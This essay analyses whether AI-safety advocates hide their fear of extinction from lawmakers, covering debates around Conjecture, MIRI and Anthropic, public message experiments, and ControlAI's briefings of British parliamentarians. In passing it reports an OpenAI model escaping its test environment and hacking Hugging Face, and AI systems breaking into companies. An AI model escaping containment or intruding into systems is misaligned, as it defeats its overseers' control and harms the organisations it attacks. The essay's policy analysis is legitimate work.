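
While Leahy and Alfour were demanding openness, ControlAI, a campaign group whose website named nobody, had a truck driving around Parliament Square in London. The truck showed a video in which Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20% and the overall chance of doom at 50%. On the back was a slogan against responsible scaling. ControlAI has since taken its warnings directly to members of parliament.

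Eric Neyman, who worked at ARC, commented under Leahy and Alfour's post to ask them to disclose any connection with ControlAI. He argued that people should know who is trying to change policy, especially when the campaign attacks those who disagree. He put the chance of a connection, broadly defined, at 97%. The website then named Andrea Miotti as the campaign's director and noted that he also worked at Conjecture, which it had not done on 18 October.

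Another commenter thought that Neyman's complaint would apply to any anonymous political speech, which people often have good reasons for. That is fair in general, but Leahy and Alfour had asked everybody else to state their aims in public. Readers who knew about the link would have read the post partly as one side's contribution to a campaign. The omission doesn't make the four-step reasoning less common, but by the authors' own standard they should have disclosed the link.

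The truck also shows how little Christiano had concealed about the danger, since his opponents could use his own estimate as an advertisement.

### Lying, misleading and withholding

Most people would not call silence a lie, as several readers told Alfour. He later explained that he uses the word for any communication that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks. This includes falsehoods, omissions and misdirection, even when accidental. He allows exceptions, such as deceiving a murderer who asks where your friend is, or keeping your private life private. He calls someone a liar only if they lie regularly.

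This definition differs from the ordinary one mainly because it doesn't depend on intent. Suppose an adviser thinks AGI development should stop, and a legislator asks her about responsible scaling policies.

| Her answer | Ordinary description | On Alfour's definition |
|---|---|---|
| "Companies can scale safely under these policies." | A lie | A lie |
| "These policies are a sensible middle ground." | Misleading, if she thinks the middle ground is unsafe | A lie, because he will conclude that she is satisfied |
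| She explains how the policies work and gives no opinion. | Withholding | A lie only if her silence predictably sounds like approval |
| "I'd rather stop altogether, but that isn't on offer, so I support these." | Honest | Honest |

Alfour's definition suits a listener deciding whom to rely on, because a legislator is equally misinformed whether or not an adviser meant to mislead him. The definition is less useful for assigning blame, since most people think deliberate deception is worse than careless deception.

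It also covers too much. A commenter on the original post takes an iron supplement once a week and doesn't mention it in conversation, so people who meet him presumably assume that he doesn't take one, but nobody would call that a lie. The obvious fix is to count only omissions that matter to the listener's decision, and Alfour moves towards this by asking for the highest standards when the subject is human extinction. An adviser's failure to mention that she wants to stop AI would then count if the legislator is relying on her to judge whether a policy is enough.

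Alfour's subtler point is that members of a group can mislead outsiders without hiding anything. A newcomer joins an organisation and raises a sensible worry. Her colleagues have heard it many times, and their polished answer persuades her. She then sincerely repeats it to outsiders, although the group developed it to defend what it was already doing. A young policy fellow could mislead a senator in this way. But this explanation fits any sincere person who disagrees with Alfour, so to use it fairly, he would have to show that the polished answer was wrong.

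Leahy and Alfour went further and called the behaviour "lying for personal gain". A critic replied that seeking influence to save the world isn't personal gain as most people understand the phrase. If so, the accusation would mislead readers about the motives of the person seeking influence, which makes it a lie by the post's own definition.

### What policy staff leave out

Eli Tyre, another commenter on the post, gave evidence more directly relevant to bills and hearings. A few months earlier, he had helped evaluate a grant and talked to several people in or near policy jobs who worried about existential risk. He thought many people in AI governance said things they believed but left out other important things because they sounded too extreme. His main example was the argument that governments should regulate frontier AI because it could help somebody make a biological weapon.

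Tyre thought that most of the people who made this argument sincerely feared such weapons. So he was describing people who chose which of their real worries to emphasise, a practice many coalition-builders defend. But he would call it a lie if an advocate, asked directly about AI takeover, implied that the risk was lower than she believed. He guessed that many of the people he had in mind would do this, but said that he had "no specific evidence", so the guess should be treated only as a sympathetic insider's impression.

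Another commenter offered Jason Matheny, the chief executive of RAND, as a real example. At a Senate hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked three witnesses about "apocalyptic" risks from AI and how soon they might arise. The first two played down the danger. Matheny said he didn't know and talked about the uncertainty over when AGI might arrive.

The commenters disagreed about this answer. One thought Peters had mainly asked about timing, in which case Matheny had simply answered him. Others thought Matheny had avoided an obvious chance to contradict the first two witnesses. One of them called it hiding but not lying, and Tyre was unsure what to call it. Tyre's suspicion also depended on what he *expected* Matheny to believe. Nobody in the discussion produced evidence of Matheny's estimate, so "I don't know" may have been true. If Matheny took the risk of such a catastrophe seriously, it would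 have been better to say so and add that he didn't know how likely it was.

### MIRI decides to be blunt

MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, spent most of its history on research and mainly addressed technical readers. By early 2024 it had decided to put policy and public communication first, because it had lost hope that researchers would solve the technical problem in time and had found officials more receptive than it expected. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, had attended a 2023 Senate forum that Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone present for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. Such a direct question would have made it difficult to conceal a fear of extinction from senators.

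In its communications strategy of 29 May 2024, MIRI set out to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its communications manager had been advised to be more diplomatic and to save credibility by not sounding weird. The manager wrote that MIRI would ignore this advice because plenty of other organisations were already taking the pragmatic approach and audiences could tell when somebody was manipulating them. The manager also argued that governments would not do anything as drastic as a shutdown unless they understood that they and their own children would otherwise die.

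In the strategy, MIRI also accuses many people at the pragmatic organisations of agreeing with it in private but giving a "watered-down version" in public. Like Leahy and Alfour, MIRI names nobody. The claim is also convenient for MIRI, because it makes the institute look as if it speaks for a silent majority.

Until governments were ready for a shutdown, MIRI wanted them to build an "off-switch", meaning the laws and technical means to halt dangerous AI projects if they later chose to. The off-switch would fit the Trojan horse charge if MIRI had hidden its aim of a shutdown, but it put the shutdown in the heading of its plan. In a footnote to the same document, MIRI says it would be tragic if humanity never built machines smarter than people; it wants to build them once somebody knows how to do so safely. Readers could easily miss the footnote, but it is on a public website, so it is poor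 evidence of concealment.

Some people inside MIRI criticised the decision. One of them, Lisa Thiergart, wanted to keep more of the focus on research, and thought that government scientists and AI companies needed technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones. A commenter on the MIRI update feared that if alignment research seemed to go well for a few years, the public would stop listening to people who had loudly called the problem hopeless. The reply from MIRI's side was that people *should* trust MIRI less if it turned out to be wrong. That is admirable, but it may not reassure a funder who worries about the movement's reputation.

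### A dinner and a book

Nate Soares's essay on courage, on the MIRI website, includes his complaint about SB 1047 and also describes a dinner with an elected official. Soares had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but he writes that the boldest thing any of them said was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with worries that were "much bigger than that", including superintelligence wiping out humanity, possibly starting within three years.

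The story is unusually specific for testimony of this kind. Soares was there, and he describes what the guests told a particular politician when he thinks they believed something much more alarming. If he is right about their beliefs, the story meets the tests of belief and silence. But the guests did not give the official a false impression of the danger, because the official was already more worried than they dared to sound. It is also only one dinner, which Soares chose in order to make a point, and he isn't free to name anyone who could confirm his account.

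Soares uses "courage" to mean stating plainly what you think the main problem is, which is compatible with good manners and compromise. He would be happy for an advocate to tell a senator that they needn't agree about extinction to work together where their interests overlap. He objects when someone who thinks superintelligence is an urgent threat says only that terrorists shouldn't get bioweapons.

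His other evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, before it was published in September 2025. The response depended heavily on whom they asked.

| People approached | Response, according to Soares |
|---|---|
| National security professionals (about seven) | Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time |
| People reached through a distant personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke | Most gave a solid endorsement |
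| Very famous strangers, such as Barack Obama | Few replied |
| Media personalities | Some said that they didn't endorse books, and many of those offered an interview |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, and some praised the book in private |

Soares admits that this evidence has been filtered, and says that the authors' attempt to keep a list of everyone they approached "devolved into chaos". The result among security professionals is still impressive, because he gives both the number approached and the number who agreed. It shows that a very blunt message can earn the respect of serious people outside the movement. But endorsing a book is a small commitment, and doesn't oblige the endorser to support any law. The people whose support would matter most for legislation were the least willing to give it publicly. None of the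 members of Congress who had praised the book in private had endorsed it when Soares wrote, so some of the silence he complains about came from politicians.

In the discussion below the MIRI essay, Soares suggested that safety advocates spend so long arguing among themselves about whether the risk is 25% or 90% that they forget they all agree the situation is reckless, and so sound hesitant in front of officials. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubted this. He didn't know anyone who spoke timidly to officials for that reason, and thought it mattered more that many safety researchers work at AI companies. Another participant guessed that people mostly fear their position will be unpopular.

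The reason for the hesitation matters to the charge of concealment. Someone who sounds hesitant because she is uncertain deceives nobody, but someone who fears for her reputation or her employer's is closer to the tactical silence that Leahy and Alfour described.

Shlegeris also thought the dinner was evidence about *which* beliefs impress officials, but not much evidence about how to express them. He thought officials had become more receptive mainly because AI had become more capable. Soares answered that congressional staff were already surprisingly receptive in the summer of 2023, and credited people who had spent years presenting them with blunt arguments and demonstrations. Both causes probably contributed, but anecdotes can't show how much each mattered.

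### Anthropic's public face

By 2026 people were arguing about whether a company could disclose its fear and still obscure it. Scott Alexander had defended Anthropic by pointing to Amodei's public estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Bensinger, speaking for himself and not for MIRI, replied by accusing the company of a "candor gap". He objected that nobody outside the field knows what that phrase means, and that Amodei said it on a stage because somebody asked him, while Anthropic had never put a plain warning on its front page.

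Bensinger proposes judging a company's openness by its average public statement, giving more weight to those it promotes most, rather than by whether it has ever said something frightening. This fits how ordinary people learn about a company, and a busy legislator may see ten cheerful product announcements for every essay about catastrophe. But Bensinger did not count the statements. His impression may be right, though a critic who looks for reassuring statements from a company that sells software will certainly find some.

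Bensinger has a stronger case against one passage that Amodei addressed to lawmakers. Amodei described "long-term risks" as abstract and distant, and suggested dealing with them indirectly, through more imminent risks that would "serve as practice for them". Bensinger objects that calling a danger distant is misleading if you expect extremely powerful AI within years. A lawmaker would take "long-term" to mean decades. But Amodei also told lawmakers openly, in the same passage, that he saw rules on nearer dangers as preparation for the larger ones, so an opponent who thinks such rules are a first step could simply quote him.

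In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its responsible scaling policy. According to PC Gamer, the new version replaced explicit references to pausing with softer language about risk management and responsible development. The reason, according to the magazine's headline, was that stopping was futile while everybody else was "blazing ahead". Bensinger says Anthropic lied to the public about the policy being a binding commitment.

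The company may have meant its promise in 2023 and changed its mind when competitors caught up. To show that it lied, Bensinger would need evidence that its leaders already expected to abandon the pledge or knew they were overstating how firm it was. But the change vindicates some early criticism. In the 2023 discussion under Leahy and Alfour's post, a sceptic predicted that a company might well not stop when the time came, because it could always argue that pausing alone wouldn't help. Somebody who had told a legislator that RSPs made a halt unnecessary would have given bad advice, even if they believed it.

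Bensinger had to withdraw some of his claims about other people. His original criticism had lumped Amodei together with a loosely defined group around Open Philanthropy. He apologised for making it sound harsher and broader than he intended, and accepted that many past and present staff of the funder had very reasonable views. He had also thought William MacAskill was fairly relaxed about AI, until Shlegeris pointed out that MacAskill had called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important" in the very text Bensinger was discussing. Bensinger had worked in the field for 13 years and still misjudged what a well-known colleague had written in public, so insiders' claims about what unnamed colleagues believe in private need more caution.

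Employees can say for themselves whether they fear extinction. On 7 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, confirmed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team and was speaking for himself, added that employees worried more the more senior they were.

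Hubinger and Marks were speaking about their own employer while it prepared to sell shares to the public, and they had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Their statements are therefore good evidence that the fear at Anthropic is real, and they don't support the claim that its staff are forbidden to mention it. Coxon, by contrast, thought that people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", in which case they had less fear to hide.

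Nolan also points out that both companies will have to disclose their risks, perhaps including existential ones, in the prospectus that American law requires before a share sale. Investors may therefore get a formal warning that lobbyists are not required to give senators.

### Whether silence is wrong and whether candour works

People who call for openness usually say that silence is both dishonest and ineffective, two claims that need different evidence. Soares reports that critics accuse him of pretending the honest course is always the effective one, to escape a painful choice between them.

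Leahy and Alfour would keep the moral claim even if the practical one were false. They say you should be honest even if you believe honesty increases the chance of doom. Somebody who judges actions only by their results could hardly accept this, since everybody might die. She could accept a weaker version, that people should nearly always refuse to tell a useful lie because they so easily persuade themselves that one is justified. MIRI's reasons for bluntness, by contrast, are mostly practical, so it would lose much of its argument if a softer message turned out to win a shutdown more reliably.

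The success of speaking openly about extinction also doesn't show that leaving it out is wrong. A biosecurity expert who leaves out extinction because she thinks it very unlikely has done nothing wrong, even if a speech about extinction would have won more votes.

Leahy and Alfour's practical argument is about coordination. An adviser who speaks out alone may well look eccentric and lose influence, but if ARC, Open Philanthropy and the safety teams at the AI companies all said the same thing, none of them would look eccentric. Each adviser can be right about the risk to her own influence, while their silence makes it riskier for anyone to speak frankly. The argument depends on the silent people agreeing with each other, and the replies from Christiano and Ryan suggest that many did not agree on a halt. It works better for a plain statement that AI might kill everyone, which hundreds of people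 signed together in May 2023.

Silence can also hurt advocates later. One commenter imagined an AI disaster on the scale of the 11 September 2001 attacks, after which safety advocates tell the government they had expected something like it, and the government asks why they never said so. Soares similarly worries about people who brief a member of Congress only on biological weapons, then return a year later to say that everyone is going to die.

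Coxon's resignation gave some indication of how politicians now respond to blunt warnings. Fortune (2026) reported that within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development. Cruz's response is striking because Soares had earlier quoted him dismissing AI regulation as a gift to China.

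It is hard to say how much of this was due to the message. AI systems had broken into real companies that summer, and the warning came from a man who had just quit his job at a leading developer. An ordinary lobbyist who used the same words in 2023 would have had neither advantage. Politicians who express alarm can also still vote against a bill months later.

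## Experiments and parliamentary campaigns: how audiences respond

Politicians might have cared less if the warning had been milder in the week Jacob Coxon resigned, but nobody can rerun that week to check. Experiments come closer to an answer by giving similar people different messages at the same time and comparing their responses. Several teams have run such experiments on the public, but the evidence about lawmakers comes mostly from campaigners who kept count of their own meetings.

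### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

AI ethics critics such as Deborah Raji think talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm that AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments. The two political scientists, who work at the University of Zurich, registered their predictions in advance. The experiments followed the same plan:

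1. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.
2. One group of participants read five items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms and a third about benefits. The fourth read nothing.
3. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, or how large its impact would be. Only the last experiment, in June 2024, asked for all three ratings.

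The table shows how the items about extinction changed people's ratings.

| Rating | First measured (February or May 2024) | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

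These judgements of significance are adjusted for the number of tests, because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses and a few of them would look true by chance.

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May 2024, which narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). The larger June experiment did not reproduce it, and its figures imply that any real fall was probably smaller than about 0.2 points. But half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so British readers may react differently.

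Participants also still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones after reading five items about the end of humanity. This study gives advocates little reason to avoid mentioning extinction for fear that people will stop caring about biased software.

But people using a rating scale can report more worry about every risk at once, whereas a parliamentary committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend that day on hiring software. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), makes this distinction, accepting that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open whether extinction talk affects institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

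Critics say that talk of extinction has helped big AI companies. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* gives Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, as an example. In September 2023 she repeated the warning about extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that these companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, by this account, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The order of events fits the critics' theory, but governments and businesses had many other reasons to want a weaker law. A comparison of hearings, budgets or enforcement staff before and after extinction became a popular subject would be better evidence.

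### Concern and action

People who want the public to worry about extinction have run their own tests, and the early results encouraged them. *AI x-risk in the news* describes surveys of people who had just read or watched a news item on the subject. Awareness of AI as a possible cause of human extinction rose by about 30% after items from Fox News, by 52% after one from *The Economist*, and by 48% after Eliezer Yudkowsky's very blunt essay in *Time*.

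In a pilot study, Wilson gave people a three-minute explanation of superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These answers probably exaggerate the effect, since people who have just read a warning can guess what the researcher hopes to hear.

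How a warning is presented also matters. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those about individual victims raised it more than those that used statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. This is a problem for anyone who warns of extinction, because it would kill all eight billion people and leave no survivor to describe it.

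Messages about extinction do much worse when researchers ask what would make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every group, while jobs and children were the strongest. They suggest three reasons: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the threat to anything in their own lives. Independent confirmation would be useful, because the team works for advocacy and campaign organisations, including the Seismic Foundation, and argues for talking about familiar harms.

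A larger British trial points the same way on extinction. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, assigned 3,467 adults at random to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the post that argues for opening with nearer harms, gives some of the scores:

| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
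| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The scores seem to be relative, with the best message set at 100, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that only 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a statement of intent. The news may also have affected the results. Anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers at the height of a scandal about fake nude images made with the chatbot Grok.

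These results are compatible with the more encouraging ones. Openness about extinction seems to work quite well for changing beliefs but badly for getting people to protest. A person can read about the risk of extinction, believe it, and have no idea what to do next, whereas someone who reads about a data centre near her home can go to a planning meeting.

Campaigners may not have to choose between the two kinds of message. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran "dial tests", in which people turn a dial to show how they feel as they listen. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends that speakers begin with jobs, children, privacy and data centres, move on to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and end with future catastrophes. According to Engagious, this works with both conservative and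 liberal men and women. Focus groups are too small to measure an effect, but the finding suggests that advocates can end a speech with catastrophe without losing the audience, which weakens the practical excuse for leaving it out.

### What a message test reveals about motives

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, has done the most to publicise these tests as evidence against the people who run them. She wrote a two-part article, "The AI Panic Campaign", for her newsletter. According to a summary in Ben's Bites, a technology newsletter that warned it might have added its own biases, she wrote that the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory had surveyed people to find out which stories best persuaded them that AI would cause human extinction. The two groups had broken the results down by age, sex and politics. The phrase "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans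 and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats.

These tests are close to useless as evidence of concealment, because a group that looks for the most persuasive way to say that AI will kill everyone plainly wants people to hear it. Weiss-Blatt complains that the groups were trying to spread panic, and the tests do support the claim that they wanted to persuade people and not only inform them. The difference between the parties supports her case slightly better. Both phrases can be accurate, but voters may reasonably dislike learning that a campaigner picked an adjective to suit their party.

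Weiss-Blatt reads the Social Change Lab trial differently. In the opening of her post on it, listed in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, she calls it a sign of an important shift in the doomers' messaging, after years of "human extinction" narratives that failed with the public. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng acknowledges learning of a large British study from the same newsletter. His description matches the Social Change Lab trial, so the two accusations appear to be a single piece of evidence.

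Social Change Lab requested $52,750 for the research in a public proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The group aimed to produce evidence that "AI safety campaigners/advocates and funders can use immediately". It planned to test how several harms, including job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk, affected people's intentions and actions. It also offered to advise at least two major advocacy groups on their messaging, brief at least five funders and publish all the results.

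So the research was meant to help campaigners choose what to say, as Ng suspected. The plan contains no advice to hide a fear of extinction, and it isn't clear that the researchers have one. Social Change Lab also studies the climate and animal movements, and its donors include the Climate Emergency Fund and two Joseph Rowntree trusts. Campaigners who read the results might drop extinction from their leaflets without saying why, or they might follow the order that Engagious recommends, and the plan can't show which they would do.

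### Seventy meetings in Washington

In May and June 2023, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety who writes as Orpheus held between 50 and 70 meetings with congressional staff. The trip was his own idea, and the Center approved it. He discusses how it went in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, where hath, another forum member, asks the questions.

A typical meeting went like this:

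1. Orpheus emailed an office cold, saying who he was and that he was preparing a response to a government consultation on AI.
2. He told the staffer, usually a fairly junior one, that he worked on "global security risks from advanced AI". Once the Center's one-sentence statement on extinction was out, he mentioned that too.
3. He described some ideas for regulation, including licences for AI developers.
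4. He took questions. Staffers often asked more about extinction, but also about deepfakes, innovation and competition with China.

He had expected people to dismiss extinction as science fiction, but they mostly didn't. Some told him they were already worried about "SkyNet-like AIs", a reference to the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. He points out that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors, so he looked for stronger signs of interest. Some staffers introduced him to colleagues or sent him work their offices were drafting, and in two cases they introduced him to a member of Congress.

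About a tenth of the offices were considering leading or joining work on legislation. But Orpheus counted only about four staffers who both cared a lot about extinction and were in a position to help. Many of the others seemed truly concerned and were glad that somebody else was dealing with it. Staffers listened to the extinction message politely and even sympathetically, but they had many other priorities.

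He also describes softening his message by typically not stressing loss of control or superintelligence. "I didn't hide it," he writes, but he included it in a longer list of dangers and rarely made it his main point. In a comment under *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, he recalled basing the list on a survey of catastrophic risks by Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director. The survey covers AI systems that go rogue alongside dangers that sound less speculative, such as malicious use.

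A staffer who took notes would have known that Orpheus worried about losing control of AI, and could have read about extinction in the statement he had helped draft, but she might not have realised how much weight he gave that risk. This falls well short of concealment, though it is evidence that the selective emphasis other insiders describe does happen, because Orpheus did it himself and says he would probably stress these dangers more if he could do it again.

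Orpheus also felt pressure from his own side. He had consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance before the trip, and a fairly prominent one told him not to go. He found that the culture discouraged "high-directness advocacy", by which he means trying to tell people what you actually think instead of what they will want to hear. He accepted that some people in Washington would lose influence by being fully direct, but the strength of the pressure surprised him.

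A commenter who had tried the same work in 2018 thought the Overton window in Congress was narrower than it looked, because people close to the military in both the United States and China want AI for economic growth and weapons. The commenter also warned that Congress hires many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen.

Orpheus later changed his advice. He considered the national security framing useful in 2023, but wrote in a follow-up comment that there was no longer much use in telling officials that AI matters for national security, since they already knew it. He wanted advocates to explain specific dangers, above all AI systems that don't do what their makers intend, and to bring draft laws.

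### ControlAI asks British lawmakers to sign

The campaign group ControlAI has tested openness on a larger scale. Leticia García Martínez, its main adviser on the UK Parliament, gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, usually with a colleague, and reports on them in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She gave 126 of the briefings to parliamentarians in person and 14 only to their staff. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords made up 35%, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

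ControlAI asked each of them to support a public statement. When it first showed the text to some staffers and MPs, they all warned, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." García Martínez admits she sometimes believed them. By February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed, and by 5 May 125 had.

The prediction was therefore wrong, and no control group is needed to show it. This is the campaign's most useful result for the argument about candour, because experienced people in Westminster gave the usual reason for avoiding the word, and over a hundred politicians then signed a statement containing it.

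The campaign can't show whether the word "extinction" won or lost signatures, because ControlAI showed every lawmaker the same text. More might have signed a version about cyberattacks, or fewer might have, because a milder danger would have seemed less urgent. To find out, ControlAI would have had to offer a random half of the lawmakers a statement without the word.

García Martínez did choose carefully how to bring up extinction. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, an earlier account posted under the name leticiagarcia (2025), she advises against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk", because the listener will ask how and an unknown policy adviser lacks the standing to convince them. She recommends saying that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called the risk a global priority, so that the listener has to wonder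 why such people would say it.

She estimates that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of a chatbot. Many assumed that if an AI system deceived its users, an engineer must have programmed it to. Some said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. A 45-minute briefing by a pleasant person could have a large effect on such an audience, whatever its content, so the results may owe as much to the briefing as to the statement.

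Party made less difference than she had expected. A lawmaker's background, for instance in computing or environmental policy, mattered more. She warns other advocates not to change their message to please a party, because politicians tell each other what they have heard. "Don't make arguments others can't repeat," she writes. That advice conflicts with the practice of testing one phrase for Republicans and another for Democrats.

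### What the signatories agreed to

The statement has four sentences. The first reports that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The second credits specialised AI with helping growth, innovation and public services, and the third warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The last says that Britain can secure the benefits and reduce the risks by keeping its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

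ControlAI also used the vocabulary of security, but mentioned extinction alongside it. A lawmaker who reads the whole text knows that the people asking for her signature are worried about extinction as well as security threats.

The statement is also milder than it first appears. It attributes the extinction claim to experts, so a signatory who thinks they exaggerate can still truthfully agree that they said it. The Labour government had already promised binding regulation, so a Labour MP who signed was endorsing her party's policy. The statement also contains no call for a ban.

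ControlAI does want superintelligence prohibited. In a comment under her 2025 post, García Martínez listed the powers ControlAI would give an AI regulator, including the power to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. By 2026 she was describing the statement as a way to raise awareness and build a coalition. She writes that as parliamentarians came to understand the problem, ControlAI could concentrate on the case for prohibiting superintelligence for the foreseeable future.

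An accelerationist could call the statement a Trojan horse, with signatories backing regulation now and hearing about the ban later. That description fits the statement better than it fits most of SB 1047, but still imperfectly, because the statement names the fear that would justify a ban and says outright that superintelligence would compromise security. A signatory who takes that sentence seriously can't be very surprised when ControlAI asks her to help prevent superintelligence. Whether an early signatory knew she was joining a campaign for a ban depends on what she heard in her meeting.

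The omission is still a little embarrassing for ControlAI. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, worked at Conjecture when Leahy and Alfour accused other advocates of lying by keeping quiet about wanting a halt. They would presumably reply that ControlAI has publicly called for a prohibition, which is true, but a peer who had read only the statement would not have known that.

### How impressive are 125 signatures?

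On the EA Forum, lgonza and a co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and call it among the fastest and most resource-efficient they found in recent British political history. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI. They used ControlAI's own figures and let it comment on the draft. They declare all this as an obvious potential conflict of interest and conclude that donors should give ControlAI more money.

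Of the politicians who met ControlAI and had not already supported the campaign, about 48.5% reportedly signed afterwards, up from about one in three in May 2025. Both figures exclude politicians who declined to meet, and those who find the idea of extinction by AI absurd are less likely to agree to a 45-minute meeting.

Later signatures were also easier to get than early ones. García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to find, and after 40 or 50 the campaign began to spread by itself, as supporters introduced colleagues and MPs saw people they trusted on the list. Politicians who signed in 2026 may have been following colleagues they trusted. Political campaigns succeed this way, but it means the 125 signatures aren't all independent judgements about extinction.

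Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs. Several of the other campaigns counted only MPs. ControlAI compares less favourably when the reported numbers are divided by the length of each campaign.

| Campaign | Support reported | Period | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 MPs, 125 parliamentarians in all | 16 months | 2.9 |
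| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against climate policies | About 50 signatories, led by MPs | 3 years | 1.4 at most |
| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | About 0.7 |
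| Results UK, against poverty | More than 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years | Not comparable |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | Not comparable |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Not comparable |

By this measure, ControlAI recruited MPs at the same pace as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the People's Pledge or the Big Ask. ControlAI's pace depends on the start date, however. lgonza and the co-author count from December 2024, but García Martínez dates her first briefings to September, which would give about 2.3 MPs a month.

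The assessment is more convincing about resources and novelty. Roughly three people at ControlAI worked on the UK Parliament, and they had no contacts there when they began. Friends of the Earth had more than 100 staff, a coalition of over 100 organisations and the singer Thom Yorke at its launch. The People's Pledge had Boris Johnson's support within ten days, and polls already showed that 61% of the public wanted a referendum. ControlAI's cause was also unfamiliar to MPs, which made them harder to recruit. According to the assessment, only one sitting legislator anywhere, Congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction by AI when ControlAI started.

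The choice of campaigns also affects the result. The assessment selected well-known and relatively successful ones, which makes it a fairly tough comparison, but eight examples picked for variety can't establish a normal rate. Signing can mean very different things in different campaigns. The Big Ask's supporters added their names to a parliamentary motion, which requires almost nothing of an MP. Yet the government put a climate bill in its programme 18 months after the launch and Parliament passed it in 2008, while ControlAI's campaign has not led to a law.

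### Ministers, an amendment and two other countries

Backbenchers can sign statements, but ministers decide government policy, and ControlAI rarely meets them. Using official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry combined.

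According to the assessment, this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because ControlAI concentrates on Parliament, where members don't have to disclose such meetings. Meeting a company also doesn't prove that a minister did what it wanted. Still, the figures give a reason to doubt that a statement signed by a hundred backbenchers, however blunt, will soon change policy. García Martínez and her colleagues have at least briefed the prime minister's office.

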